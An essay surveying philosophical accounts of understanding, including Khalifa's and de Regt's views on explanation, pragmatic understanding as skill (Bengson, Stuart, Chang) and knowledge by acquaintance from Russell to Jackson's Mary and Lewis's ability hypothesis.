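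A defender of Khalifa could reply that the daughter doesn't know the explanation, because she doesn't have the concept of pressure. Perhaps having that concept requires being able to draw some inferences with it, such as that greater pressure on one side of an object pushes it towards the other. Newman answers with an example from logic. "Not both A and B" entails "if A, then not B". Many students know what "not", "and" and "if" mean, and know on their teacher's authority that the second sentence follows from the first, but need several examples before they can see why. If having a concept required seeing everything that follows from it, hardly anyone would have any concepts.

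This is a good answer, because people can know all the sentences of an explanation, in the ordinary sense of "know", and still be unable to do much with them. But Newman also argues that, because making an inference means doing something, the missing know-how isn't propositional. Intellectualists agree that people do something when they infer, but deny that this settles what knowing how to infer consists in. Newman's own model of the mind doesn't settle it either. In that model, people store knowledge as "if–then" rules, and they understand an explanation when further rules of inference link these together, so that one sets off the next. Links that lead to successful predictions grow stronger. An intellectualist could describe all these rules as propositions that a person knows and uses without consulting them.

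Kelp (2015), in *Understanding Phenomena*, argues against ability accounts of understanding. Kelp imagines a being who knows everything but can't draw inferences, make predictions or manipulate ideas in any way. It doesn't need to, since it already knows all the results. Kelp finds it plausible that this being understands everything, in which case understanding can't require an ability to infer.

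Intuitions about such a strange being are weak evidence, and Kelp's own account makes the case harder to assess. Kelp grants that knowledge alone isn't enough for understanding. Someone might learn four facts about why a piece of litmus paper turned red, each from a different person speaking a different language, but understand very little because they haven't yet put the facts together. Kelp therefore requires knowledge to be "well-connected", which means that a person must base some beliefs on others in a way that reflects what explains or supports what. But it is hard to see how a being that can't infer anything could base one belief on another. If it can't, it resembles the person with four unconnected facts.

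### What Khalifa's later account allows

Khalifa has since given abilities a larger role in his account of understanding. Kelp reports that by 2013 Khalifa treated a student who memorizes an explanation as having some understanding, but less than someone who knows more details or better explanations. On this view, the person who memorized the pendulum formula would have a little understanding rather than none.

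According to Höhl's *Scientific Understanding* (2024), the central principle of Khalifa's 2017 book is that, other things being equal, one person understands why something happens better than another if they grasp more of the correct explanations and the relations between them, or if their grasp is closer to scientific knowledge. For Khalifa, scientific knowledge has to come from evaluating explanations, which means considering plausible rival explanations, comparing them using good methods and evidence, and forming beliefs accordingly. He also holds that someone's grasp improves if they can use explanatory information in more ways to achieve scientific goals.

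Considering, comparing and using are things people can do more or less well, so Khalifa, like de Regt, gives abilities a role in understanding. For Khalifa, they matter because they help to make something scientific knowledge, or a better grasp of an explanation, whereas de Regt thinks that understanding a theory is itself an ability to use it.

The two accounts sometimes have different implications, so the dispute isn't only about words. A student might reason very well with the kinetic theory but never have heard of its old rival, the caloric theory, on which heat is a fluid that flows from hot things to cold ones. By de Regt's test, the kinetic theory is fully intelligible to this student. By Khalifa's standard, a classmate who reasons equally well and can also explain why physicists gave up the caloric theory understands heat better. Khalifa seems right about the classmate, but de Regt's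 criteria don't measure degrees of understanding, so he has no obvious way to agree. De Regt seems right that weighing up rival theories is no substitute for being able to work with one. Neither point shows whether the student's ability to work with the kinetic theory is a kind of propositional knowledge.

### Höhl's account

Höhl takes a middle position, that scientific understanding is an ability inseparable from knowledge. On her account, a scientist who understands a phenomenon grasps it and can explain it, so understanding requires explanation, as it does for both de Regt and Khalifa. She also gives the scientific community a role in what its members understand. She thinks it matters whether understanding is an ability or a kind of knowledge, because people acquire know-how and knowledge of facts in very different ways.

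Her case study is how zebrafish helped biologists understand the way genes control vertebrate development, in research that brought together molecular genetics and the study of embryos. Zebrafish embryos are transparent and grow outside the mother, so biologists can watch their organs form. In the 1990s, teams led by Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard in Tübingen and Wolfgang Driever in Boston exposed male fish to a chemical that causes random mutations, bred their descendants, and searched for embryos that developed abnormally. For example, embryos with one mutation, *no tail*, form neither a tail nor a proper notochord, the rod that supports the body of an early embryo, so biologists can infer that the normal gene helps to build those parts.

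Someone who knew no genetics would see such an embryo only as a deformed fish, while someone who knew genetics but had never studied normal embryos might miss a subtle defect. The case therefore fits Höhl's claim that knowledge and ability depend on each other in practice, but it is less useful for deciding whether understanding is knowledge or ability. Khalifa could accept all of this and say that biologists used their abilities to gain knowledge of an explanation, and that their understanding consists in this knowledge.

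### Understanding without a theory

Both of de Regt's criteria mention theories, and several critics think this is too demanding. Kelp uses an example that Peter Lipton took from Galileo. If heavy things fell faster than light ones, a light stone tied to a heavy one should hold it back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should also fall faster, which is a contradiction. Anyone who follows this argument seems to understand why the rate of fall doesn't depend on weight, without having a theory of falling bodies.

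Zhao and Wang, in *Experiments and Phenomenological Laws in Scientific Understanding*, argue that experiments can also provide explanatory understanding without a theory, as can phenomenological laws, which describe regularities but not what produces them. *Understanding Physics* (2021) makes a different complaint, that de Regt leaves out questions about what something is. The kinetic theory, for instance, lets physicists explain what heat is as well as why the pressure rises.

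De Regt has replied that he uses "theory" to mean any collection of principles that guides research, even if nobody has written it down. This protects the criterion, but if Galileo's assumptions about the two stones count as a theory, it is hard to think of any reasoning that doesn't involve one.

In August 2026 de Regt and nine co-authors tested the account on nine disciplines. For each discipline, they asked which explanations, theories and models scientists use, which qualities scientists value in them, and which skills scientists need.

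| Discipline | Skills | What makes a theory or model easier to use |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical physics | Mathematical and geometric reasoning | Symmetries, tractable equations, diagrams, physical mechanisms |
| Astrophysics | Visual imagination or mathematical derivation | Being able to see how assumptions shape a result |
| Chemistry | Spotting patterns in structural formulas, switching between models | Pictures of molecules, concepts that cover whole classes of them |
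| Geoscience | Modelling physical processes, reconstructing past conditions | Sketches, geometry, visual output |
| Biology | Theoretical reasoning, handling specimens and equipment, social skills | Visualizability, mechanisms |
| Neuroscience | Pattern recognition, reasoning about what would happen otherwise | Qualitative interpretations of abstract mathematics |
| Psychology | Experimental design, statistics, analogy, empathy | Simplicity, analogies |
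| Engineering | Breaking a system down into functions, analogy | Usefulness for redesign, visual output |
| Mathematics | Intuition, manipulating objects in the mind | Natural definitions that are easy to picture |

Chemistry fits the account very well. Chemists can solve the equations of quantum mechanics exactly only for the tiniest molecules. For other molecules, they picture the regions where electrons are likely to be, and judge whether two molecules could line up so that these regions overlap and a bond forms. They do this without calculating, as de Regt's test requires.

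Intelligibility can divide a single field, as it does in geoscience. Some researchers use the physics of water and sediment to study why a river splits into two stable branches. Others use old deposits to study why rivers abandon one channel for another. They recognized only early this century that an unstable split is an important part of how a river changes course. Their theories still aren't intelligible to researchers without the right background and skills, and the two groups share no general understanding.

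Other disciplines fit less well:

- Neuroscience has many models but almost no fundamental theories, so there is often no theory for the criteria to apply to.
- Exact calculation plays little part in some of biology, such as natural history, so being able to do without it proves nothing.
- Many psychological theories explain only how something could possibly happen, which de Regt's first criterion doesn't cover.
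- Engineers rely on software that colours in the parts of a building under most stress. They can then reason without calculating, but only because a computer has done the calculation.
- Mathematicians don't study phenomena in the usual sense at all. To apply the criteria, the co-authors have to treat theorems as phenomena and definitions as theories.

The co-authors chose practices that the account could accommodate, so it isn't surprising that they found some in every discipline. The practices that fit poorly are more informative because they appeared despite this selection. Some skills may also be impossible to identify from finished research. For this reason, the philosopher Luana Poliseli worked alongside an ecologist during a project and helped develop the rules of thumb that guided its explanations and models, according to the Austrian research institute KLI.

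Because some fields lack theories, de Regt and colleagues propose replacing "theory" with "representation" in both criteria. A model can then be intelligible in its own right. Someone would pass the revised test if they saw from the Lotka–Volterra equations, without solving them, that the lynx population will peak after the hare population. Surprisingly, this version of the test comes from a 2025 paper by Daniel Kostić and Khalifa. Khalifa can accept it as a test of whether people can use a model and consistently hold that understanding consists in knowledge. But its origin suggests that the two sides now largely agree about how to tell whether someone finds a model intelligible.

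### Technological understanding

De Jong and De Haro (2025), in *Technological Understanding*, extend de Regt's account from theories to artifacts. They define technological understanding as the ability to use an artifact to achieve a practical aim, much as scientists use a theory to explain a phenomenon. "Use" here includes designing an artifact and thinking of new purposes for it. Strictly speaking, what people understand in this way is the aim, because they see how to achieve it.

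They analyse an artifact into a physical structure, a phenomenon that the structure produces, and a direct aim, which serves a further aim outside the artifact. In a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner, the structure includes a superconducting magnet and several coils. The phenomenon is the production of a digital image, the direct aim is an image of the required quality, and the further aim is to examine patients without cutting them open. Their test for intelligibility closely follows de Regt's. An artifact is intelligible to someone who can recognize the characteristic consequences of operating it without operating it. A radiologist can foresee how a change in the magnetic field or the radio pulses will alter the image, but most patients cannot.

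Unlike a scientist who wants to explain why the pressure of a gas rises, a designer can choose a different phenomenon if the first one proves difficult. Engineers who want to build a quantum computer, for example, have tried several kinds of physical system. De Jong and De Haro argue that these engineers understood the physics well but didn't yet have technological understanding, because nobody had found a combination of structure and phenomenon that worked on the necessary scale.

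That verdict depends on a doubtful criterion. De Jong and De Haro count an aim as technologically understood if people can achieve it by using an artifact. But engineers might know how to build a machine and lack only the money or a pure enough material. Conversely, a hospital assistant who has learned which button to press can produce a good scan. De Jong and De Haro can exclude the assistant by requiring that the scanner also be intelligible to its user, but then the ability to foresee what the scanner will do matters more to understanding than success in using it.

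## Pragmatic understanding

De Regt thinks skill matters because it helps scientists use theories to explain phenomena. Some philosophers go further and hold that skill is itself a kind of understanding, even in people who can't explain anything. Bengson gives the example of Phil Niekro, a baseball pitcher known for his knuckleball, a pitch that flutters on its way to the batter. Niekro probably couldn't have explained the flutter, while a physicist who can explain it may be unable to throw the pitch. Bengson thinks both understand the knuckleball.

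Stuart points out that philosophers of science have mostly set this kind of understanding aside. Khalifa, for instance, mentions in a footnote that a person can understand how to play the guitar, but only to say that this "is clearly not explanatory". Yet it matters whether such skill counts as understanding. If a radiologist's trained eye is only a means to understanding, its value lies in the facts it reveals, such as that a patient has a tumour, and a layperson who was told the same facts would be no worse off. If the trained eye is itself a kind of understanding, the radiologist still understands X-ray images better than the layperson, however many facts the layperson is told.

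### Grasping a method

Bengson holds that practical understanding (his name for pragmatic understanding) consists in grasping a method rather than having an ability. A novice who knows how to use a fretsaw, a thin-bladed saw for cutting curves, may still catch the blade and make haphazard cuts. A master grasps how the steps fit together, for example that several short pull strokes should follow a turn of the blade. She also knows which methods work better for maple, and can adapt them when the wood is damp or the saw is unfamiliar.

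Bengson says the master has a good "conception" of the method, meaning a way of thinking of it. Her conception is correct, covers everything important, connects the steps with one another, and is consistent with how she thinks of related things, such as wood, and she has mastered the concepts it involves. A physicist's conception of the knuckleball can have the same five features, but it answers questions, whereas the master's conception guides her actions. Bitzer, a schoolboy in Dickens's *Hard Times*, has a much poorer conception of horses. He can recite that a horse eats grass and has forty teeth, twenty-four of them grinders, but nothing in his list connects the grinders with eating grass.

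Bengson calls this account intellectualist because conceiving of something engages the intellect. But he doesn't think a conception consists of beliefs in propositions. If he is right, practical understanding can be intellectual without being propositional.

### Having the right abilities

Delarivière and Van Kerkhove (2021), in *The mark of understanding*, reject the idea of an inner grasp. In their view, understanding something means having enough of the abilities appropriate to it in the context. They borrow an example from Jeremy Avigad. If Avigad had to explain what he means by saying that his friend Paolo understands group theory, a branch of algebra, he would say that Paolo can give examples of groups, apply the main theorems and solve textbook exercises. He wouldn't describe what goes on in Paolo's mind.

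Delarivière and Van Kerkhove also argue that nobody can observe another person's grasp directly. If an extremely competent mathematician turned out to have very unusual mental states, we would change our views about which states go with understanding rather than conclude that she didn't understand mathematics. An obvious objection is that people can give correct answers by luck or from memory. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove reply that such people will fail when the questions change slightly, and that their lack of understanding consists in this failure.

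This seems right about how people find out whether someone understands, but it doesn't show what understanding is. Doctors usually recognize measles by its symptoms, but the disease itself is an infection. Bengson's main argument against ability accounts is also weak. He says the physicist's understanding of the knuckleball can't consist in practical ability, since she can't throw one. But explaining and predicting are abilities too, and she has those.

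Bengson has a better argument in a 2007 paper with Marc Moffett. They claim that misunderstanding can destroy know-how without destroying the ability. In their best-known example, a figure skater called Irina is wrong about how to do a Salchow jump, but because of a neurological abnormality, her body makes the right movements whenever she tries to make the wrong ones. She can do the jump reliably, but she doesn't seem to know how to do it or to understand what she is doing. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove could answer that she lacks other relevant abilities, such as teaching the jump or correcting someone else's. That is plausible, but she could hardly teach the jump without thinking of it correctly, which is what Bengson requires.

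### An ecologist's sketches

Stuart objects that Bengson gets the order wrong. Scientists have to make a new procedure work before they can set out its steps, so they may master it before anyone grasps the method. As evidence, Stuart cites Luana Poliseli's work with an ecologist, which she describes in *The emergence of scientific understanding in current ecological research practice* (2020).

Poliseli met the ecologist more than 45 times over four years, while he studied how native bees pollinate farmland in the Chapada Diamantina region of Brazil. He drew more than 21 sketches and diagrams of the system. While drawing them he noticed gaps in the published research, so he went back to the literature and then drew a new sketch. He also redefined the phenomenon, from the diversity of pollinating insects in general to the make-up of native bee communities and the pollination they provide. He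 eventually gave up his original aim of modelling the mechanism and developed a broader conceptual framework. Poliseli concludes that he came to understand the system in stages, and that what he understood at each stage improved his skills for the next. He relied at first on skills he already had, and later on imagining how the bees would fare in different landscapes.

The study only partly supports the conclusion Stuart draws from it, that ecologists often develop skills before they make the corresponding methods explicit. Poliseli followed one ecologist, and she calls her general conclusions hypothetical. In the first year, she and the ecologist also wrote rules of thumb for building the model, such as sketching the mechanism and identifying the levels at which it was organized. He therefore had an explicit method from early on, though no rule specified which sketches to throw away. By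 the end he had turned the instructions into questions, such as which levels matter most for understanding the phenomenon. This looks more like a method and a skill developing together than a skill coming first.

Bengson also has a good reply even if skills do come first, because he allows a person's conception of a method to be implicit, or to pick the method out by demonstration. A four-year-old can know that she wiggles her ears by doing *this*, without being able to describe what she does. Similarly, the ecologist may have grasped a way of revising his sketches long before he could describe it.

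The reply makes it harder to say what grasp adds to skill, especially since Bengson accepts that mastering such a conception may require abilities. He can still say that grasp explains the skill, including why the skill extends to unfamiliar cases. Stuart suspects that even this difference will disappear, because if Strevens is right that grasp is an ability, Bengson's account may become an ability account.

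### Leonelli, Westerblad and Chang

Other philosophers start from what scientists do in the laboratory or the field. Sabina Leonelli, a philosopher of biology, argued in 2009 that scientists understand a phenomenon through their ability to coordinate theoretical knowledge of it with embodied knowledge, which they gain by handling specimens and instruments. Poliseli reports that Leonelli distinguishes three kinds of skill: theoretical skills; performative skills, which people can acquire only by working with materials; and the social skills of working to a research community's standards. A biologist's understanding may be mainly theoretical, mainly embodied or a balance of the two.

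This explains why having both kinds of knowledge may not be enough for understanding. A biologist might know the genetics of zebrafish and be very good at preparing embryos, but never use one to guide the other. Niekro wouldn't count as understanding the knuckleball either if he had no theory of it at all. This need not be a problem for Leonelli, whose subject is scientific understanding.

Westerblad (2023), in *Making Sense of Understanding*, combines elements of Bengson's and Stuart's views. Westerblad's "operational understanding" concerns the methods that guide people when they do something successfully, but the psychological state of understanding is a matter of skill. A related manuscript by Kieval and Westerblad identifies pragmatic understanding with a set of methodological principles. Stuart worries that, because principles can take the form of propositions, a person would need something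 more to act on them, such as a grasp of the principles or a further skill. This worry resembles Ryle's regress. Westerblad's thesis seems less exposed to it because it already includes skill.

Hasok Chang, who supervised that thesis, makes the broadest claim, arguing in *Active Knowledge* (Chang 2022) that knowledge in the primary sense is the ability to do things and that every other kind depends on it. For example, nobody can know a proposition without being able to use a language, or do mathematics without being able to count. Propositional knowledge contributes to active knowledge in turn, because people use what they know to solve problems.

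Chang thinks active knowledge requires a kind of understanding as well as reliable ability. He quotes Paul Snowdon's remark that nobody would say he *knows how* to digest a three-course meal just because he can do it. Chang explains this understanding as "operational coherence". An activity is operationally coherent when a person coordinates actions and thoughts with one another, and with the circumstances, to achieve an aim. The person need not be able to describe the coordination.

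Chang's example is the chemistry of Antoine Lavoisier in the late eighteenth century. Lavoisier and his colleagues carried out reactions, collected the gases, and weighed the ingredients and products, so they could track substances through a reaction by their weights. They would have learned much less from the weighing if they had let the gases escape. Each activity helped the others serve the common aim of finding out what substances are made of.

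A sceptic might say that an astrologer's activities fit together too. The astrologer calculates where the planets are, draws up a chart and uses it to advise a client. Chang can answer that coherence depends on whether the activity achieves its aim, and that people learn from experience which combinations of actions work. But he describes coherence mostly through metaphors of things fitting together harmoniously, so coherence is hard to measure separately from success.

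### Stuart's definition

Stuart's definition also starts from ability but adds more precise conditions. Someone has pragmatic understanding of a system if and only if:

- they have the skills to manipulate the system or its parts;
- with these skills they can achieve their goals successfully and robustly;
- they are responsible for having gained the skills, in a way that deserves praise.

Skills are abilities that people learn and can control. Stuart adds that they usually come in groups, as when someone who learns the guitar also learns to read music and recognize chords by ear. The relevant skills are moderately general. Playing the guitar is a better example than playing one particular guitar, which is too specific, or being musical, which is too general.

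"Robustly" means that the skill keeps working when conditions change. A microscopist who can get a sharp image from only one microscope has a less robust skill than a colleague who can get one from any microscope. A person's understanding increases as their skills become more robust, or let them do more things or do them better. The goals need not be scientific, so a pianist can have pragmatic understanding too.

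The last condition reflects Stuart's view that understanding is an achievement. Here Stuart follows Gwen Bradford, who holds that people achieve something when they competently and intentionally carry out a process that takes a lot of effort.

Pragmatic understanding must also be *of* something. A chemist skilled at producing a reaction understands both how to produce it and what she can do with it afterwards. Stuart describes this using the psychologist James Gibson's term "affordance", an action that a thing makes possible for a particular agent. A staircase affords climbing to an adult but not to a newborn baby. Stuart includes mental actions, so a diagram can afford an inference. The pendulum formula affords the reasoner, but not the memorizer, a quick way to work out the effect of a longer string.

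A thing's "affordance space" is the set of all its affordances, and a skilled person understands this space. A pianist understands the affordance space of the piano. A physicist skilled with quantum mechanics understands the affordance space of its concepts and equations, and a geneticist may understand that of the fruit fly.

Stuart describes this space as containing the possibilities that "the agent can recognize", which is ambiguous. Suppose a beginner can think of only two things to do with a pendulum and does both very well. She understands all of the space if it contains only what she recognizes, but only a small part if it contains what any scientist could recognize. The second reading fits better with Stuart's claim that people understand more when they can do more.

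### Four test cases

The first two conditions deal well with ordinary eyesight. Sharper eyesight lets people see more detail but doesn't make them understand more, just as standing in an archive doesn't make someone understand history. A radiologist's trained eye, unlike eyesight, is a skill. Stuart uses this contrast to argue against accounts based on ability alone. But Delarivière and Van Kerkhove could accept it, because a layperson with perfect eyesight still lacks the abilities appropriate to X-ray images, such as finding tumours.

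A harder case is understanding a stop sign in the United States, which Linda Zagzebski gave as an example of understanding so easy that it takes only simple past experience. Stuart replies that an adult who quickly learns a new traffic sign may have a "deviant" kind of pragmatic understanding that doesn't deserve praise. Stuart also argues that learning to read a sign takes a child a lot of effort, which deserves praise, although we don't praise a working scientist for being able to read.

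The first reply conflicts with the definition, under which people have pragmatic understanding *only* if they deserve praise for their skills. The second makes understanding depend on who is judging and by what standard. The scientist reads at least as well as the child, so it would be odd to say that only the child understands the sign.

Stuart's third case is a climate scientist who is skilled at building AI models that find patterns in climate data but believes she is bad at it, perhaps because she has faced years of bias. On an internalist version of the definition, she has pragmatic understanding only if she recognizes her skills, while on an externalist version she has it either way. Stuart doesn't choose between the two.

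The externalist version seems better. If the internalist is right, the scientist could gain understanding from a compliment and lose it after a rude review, while her models stayed equally good. Internalists might object that someone who misjudges her own skills won't know when to rely on them. But that is a shortcoming in a different skill, assessing her own work. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove treat the ability to explain oneself in a similar way. They note that mathematicians can recognize a proof but find it notoriously hard to say what they are recognizing. In their view, the mathematicians still understand proof, but less completely than if they could explain it.

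In the fourth case, the skilled person has a false theory. Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. They also knew how to obtain metals by heating ores with charcoal, which they thought was rich in phlogiston. The procedure worked, though the charcoal actually removes oxygen from the ore. Stuart holds that these chemists had pragmatic understanding, even if they misdescribed what they were trying to do. An externalist can replace their stated goals with goals we now consider worthwhile.

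A chemist who believed in phlogiston and heated ore to obtain metal succeeded. If he also wanted to put phlogiston into the ore, he failed, because phlogiston doesn't exist. He had pragmatic understanding with respect to the first goal but not the second. Bengson can agree, since the chemist had a correct conception of the method and was wrong only about why it worked. The case suggests that pragmatic understanding can survive when scientists abandon the theory that once accompanied it.

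### Do other kinds of understanding require skill?

Stuart argues that pragmatic understanding is often necessary for the other kinds. For explanatory understanding, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To understand why something happens, a person must grasp an explanation, and merely hearing the words isn't enough.
2. Grasping an explanation is an ability, such as the ability to recognize instances of a property (Strevens) or to anticipate what a change would do (Grimm).
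3. In science people have to learn this ability, because nobody is born able to use concepts such as enthalpy. It is therefore a skill.
4. People usually deserve praise for gaining such skills.
5. So in science, explanatory understanding usually requires pragmatic understanding.

The argument for objectual understanding is similar, but it concerns grasping dependencies rather than explanations. For example, physicists needed great skill to derive the existence of black holes from Einstein's equations. Stuart adds that even Khalifa gives abilities a role, since Khalifa holds that possessing a concept means being able to use it correctly.

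The inference from grasp to skill is doubtful. Sullivan argues that philosophers who treat understanding as know-how confuse epistemic abilities with practical ones. If grasping an explanation takes only epistemic abilities, like the ability to tell a red traffic light from a green one, it may require only ordinary knowledge. Stuart can reply that people must learn to recognize enthalpy, unlike colours. But skills are also under a person's control, and grasp often isn't. English speakers have learned English, yet they can't help understanding someone who shouts "fire". Likewise, a student who has seen why a ramp pushes on a block may be unable to stop seeing it. Stuart accepts that people sometimes use their grasp without controlling it, and says that they then need only the non-praiseworthy kind of pragmatic understanding. But by Stuart's own account of skill, they wouldn't be using a skill.

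Even if grasp is a skill, it may be a skill with theories and models rather than with the phenomenon they explain. An astronomer can explain why a star exploded but can't manipulate stars. She is skilled with theories and models, so by Stuart's definition she has pragmatic understanding of those, and at most indirectly of the star. Similarly, an ecologist may be very good at using the Lotka–Volterra equations but very bad at managing real hares. The argument therefore supports de Regt's claim that scientists need to be able to use their theories, but it doesn't show that they need any skill with the phenomenon.

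It also doesn't follow that skill is a kind of understanding, since something can be necessary for understanding without being an example of it. Stuart argues separately that skill is a kind of understanding, pointing out that philosophers such as Wittgenstein and Catherine Elgin describe understanding in general as an ability to use what one knows. That suggests skill is part of understanding a subject, but it doesn't show that Niekro's skill is understanding, since he may know very little about knuckleballs beyond how to throw them. Bengson's comparison is more helpful. Skill comes in degrees, its parts fit together, it extends to new situations, and nobody gets it by memorizing a list. Understanding differs from isolated knowledge in much the same ways. This is a good reason to call skill a kind of understanding, though an intellectualist about skill could accept the label and still say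 that skilled people know propositions in a practical way.

### Must understanding deserve praise?

Bengson and Stuart both say that understanding is praiseworthy, but they mean different things. Bengson means that understanding is a good state to be in, so saying that someone understands is a compliment. Stuart means that people must deserve credit for how they gained their skills.

Stuart's requirement seems too strong. Two radiologists could be equally good at finding tumours, explaining their mistakes and teaching students, even though one trained for ten years and the other gained her abilities overnight when a surgeon rewired her brain. By Stuart's definition, only the first understands X-ray images, yet a patient would have no reason to prefer the first one's opinion. Stuart could reply that the second has no skills, because skills come from practice, but she can do everything the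 first can, so it is hard to see what she fails to understand. Similarly, a gifted student who learns in an afternoon what takes her classmates a term understands the material as well as they do, even if she deserves less credit for effort.

The requirement also makes little difference in the test cases. Eyesight is already excluded because it isn't a learned ability for a particular task. Stuart concedes that responsibility is already part of skill to some extent, and states it separately because it matters to a later argument that AI systems can't have pragmatic understanding. Without the requirement, Stuart also wouldn't need a deviant kind of understanding, because a driver who has learned what a stop sign means would have a small amount of the ordinary kind.

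## Knowledge by acquaintance

The builder in the pendulum example is skilled with pendulums, but has also seen them swing and felt them pull on the string. If this direct awareness is knowledge, the memorizer may also lack a kind of knowledge that isn't skill. Several languages have a separate verb for this kind of knowing. French speakers use *connaître* for knowing a person or a city and *savoir* for knowing a fact. The philosopher John Grote pointed to such pairs in 1865, when he distinguished "knowledge of acquaintance" from "knowledge-about". Bertrand Russell later argued that all knowledge rests on acquaintance.

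### Russell on acquaintance and description

Russell gives his definition in *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description*, a chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). In slightly simplified form, it is:

A person is acquainted with a thing if and only if they are directly aware of it, without relying on inference or knowledge of truths.

When Russell looks at his table, he is acquainted with its colour. He can add that the colour is brown and rather dark, but learning these truths about it doesn't help him know the colour itself any better. He thinks he knows it "perfectly and completely" just by seeing it. In his 1911 paper on knowledge by acquaintance, Russell stresses that acquaintance is a relation between a person and an object, not a judgement about the object.

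By contrast, we know a thing by description when we know that exactly one thing has a certain property. Most people know Bismarck this way, for example as the first Chancellor of the German Empire. Russell thinks that only Bismarck himself could be acquainted with Bismarck, and that even his friends knew him only by description, as the person whose body caused certain sights and sounds.

Russell excludes the table for the same reason. He is directly aware only of "sense-data", the colours, shapes and textures that make up the table's appearance. He could doubt that there is a table, but he couldn't doubt the sense-data. He therefore knows the table only as the physical object that causes them, which requires him to know the truth that some physical object does cause them. He is also acquainted with his own thoughts and feelings, and with things he remembers.

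Russell held that thinking requires acquaintance with universals, meaning general qualities and relations, as well as with sense-data. In his view, people can understand a proposition only if they are acquainted with everything it is composed of, since otherwise they wouldn't know what they were thinking about, and every proposition involves at least one universal. For example, we know that if A comes before B, and B comes before C, then A comes before C. This is not about any particular things, so Russell concluded that we must be acquainted with the relation *before* itself.

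In 1912 Russell called acquaintance with the self probable but not certain. When he looked inward he found particular thoughts and feelings, never an "I" that had them. But he also knew that *he* was acquainted with a patch of colour, and it was hard to see how he could know this without being acquainted with himself.

By Russell's definition, the builder is acquainted only with moving patches of colour and a pull on the fingers, not with any pendulum. The builder may also be acquainted with the relation *slower than*, but so is anyone who has watched one thing move more slowly than another. All thinking involves acquaintance of this kind, so it can't explain what the builder has that the memorizer lacks.

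### Trees, cities and film stars

Many later philosophers use "acquaintance" more broadly. Miller holds that people can be acquainted with a tree by seeing it, or with a stone by holding it. Such acquaintance can be incomplete, as when a closer look at the branches would improve it, or mistaken, as when the tree is a fake. Miller counts awareness as knowledge only if the perceiver can also notice that she is perceiving something, which excludes cats and dogs.

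Knowledge of cities and people is harder to explain as acquaintance. In *What Acquaintance Teaches*, Grzankowski and Tye point out that one whiff of skunk is enough to know the smell, but a month in Trafalgar Square isn't enough to know London. Similarly, someone who sat silently in a small room with Brad Pitt for a few hours still wouldn't know him. Perhaps knowing London requires knowing many facts about it as well as experiencing it. Or perhaps it requires only acquaintance with enough of its parts, including its main places, sounds and smells, and general layout.

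The suggestion about parts would keep knowledge of London free of propositional knowledge, but it has trouble accounting for knowledge of the city's layout. A tourist who travelled everywhere by underground might be acquainted with every landmark and have no idea how they fit together. It is hard to describe what this tourist is missing without mentioning facts, such as that the Tower is downriver from Westminster. For someone who wants to know how pendulums behave, a pendulum is more like London than like the smell of skunk. A glance at a pendulum is enough to be acquainted with it in Miller's sense, but not to know that longer pendulums swing more slowly.

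### Is acquaintance a separate kind of knowledge?

Grzankowski and Tye argue that acquaintance isn't propositional by comparing it with love. John's belief that Bill is kind is true or false, but it makes no sense to ask whether his love for Bill is true or false, because loving someone doesn't involve representing them as being any particular way. Knowing the smell of skunk seems similar in this respect. Katalin Farkas has questioned whether such a state meets the usual standards for knowledge. Grzankowski and Tye reply that those are standards for propositional knowledge, so it's no surprise that acquaintance doesn't meet them. This is fair, but their comparison then shows only that acquaintance isn't propositional. It doesn't show that acquaintance is knowledge, since love isn't propositional either and nobody thinks it is a kind of knowledge.

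Miller argues that acquaintance and know-how are probably not reducible to propositional knowledge, because people can have propositional knowledge of their own lack of propositional knowledge, and nothing similar is true of the other two. Suppose Ann has wondered whether a pendulum's period depends on its weight and has suspended judgement. She knows that she doesn't know whether it does. But nobody can be acquainted with their own lack of acquaintance with a red patch, because they can't be aware of an absence. They might see a blue patch in its place and conclude that they aren't seeing a red one, but that conclusion is a belief rather than acquaintance. Likewise, it makes little sense to say that someone who can't ride a bicycle knows how not to know how to ride one.

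Miller also holds that acquaintance does not reduce to know-how, since nobody needs a learned technique to be aware of a toothache. A biologist does need one to see a bacterium through a microscope, but that technique is how she becomes acquainted with the bacterium, not the acquaintance itself.

The toothache example is convincing, but the argument from ignorance isn't. Someone who looks out of the window can see that it is raining, which is propositional knowledge, but someone who hasn't looked can't *see* that they don't know whether it is raining. They have to know this in some other way. So propositional knowledge gained by sight also can't be used to detect its own absence, and Miller's argument doesn't rule out that acquaintance is propositional knowledge too. The comparison with love avoids this problem because it concerns what acquaintance is, not how people get it.

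### What Mary learns

Frank Jackson described a more famous test case in 1982. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* explains, Mary is a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. From lectures on a black-and-white television, she has learned every physical fact about colour vision. Then she leaves the room and sees colours for the first time. Jackson argued as follows:

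1. Before she leaves, Mary knows all the physical facts about colour vision.
2. When she leaves, she learns what it is like to see red.
3. What she learns is a fact.
4. So some facts aren't physical.

Jackson was arguing against physicalism, the view that all facts are physical. Mary is also an extreme version of the memorizer who has learned every truth about pendulums, so it matters what kind of knowledge she gains.

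One answer is that Jackson was right and Mary learns a new fact. David Chalmers defends this in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Knowledge Argument*, arguing that nobody could use physical knowledge alone to deduce what she learns. Others think she learns an old fact in a new way, much as a man who sees burning trousers in a mirror comes to realise that they are his own. Jackson has since changed his mind. In *Postscript on Qualia* he holds that one could in principle deduce the redness of red from enough information about the physical world, though it's hard to imagine how.

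David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow answered that Mary gains abilities. Lewis's postscript to *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* considers someone who has never tasted Vegemite, a salty yeast spread. No amount of science will tell this person what it tastes like, so opponents of physicalism conclude that tasting it provides a special kind of information. *What Experience Teaches* (Lewis 1988) replies that knowing what an experience is like is the ability to remember, imagine and recognize it. A lecture can't give Mary these abilities, just as it can't teach her to swim. If intellectualists are right about know-how, though, Lewis can't simply assume that gaining it is different from learning a fact. Schwarz's *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not* adds that Lewis used "information" in a special sense, and that readers have wrongly taken him to deny that Mary gains any propositional knowledge.

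*Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten* objects that Lewis gets the order wrong, because Mary must learn what red is like before she can imagine or recognize it. Suppose a shopper looks at one of forty nearly identical white paints. While she looks, she knows exactly what that white is like, but a minute later she can't imagine it or pick it out from the others. Lewis could say that she has the abilities only while she is looking, but being able to remember a color only while seeing it hardly counts as being able to remember it.

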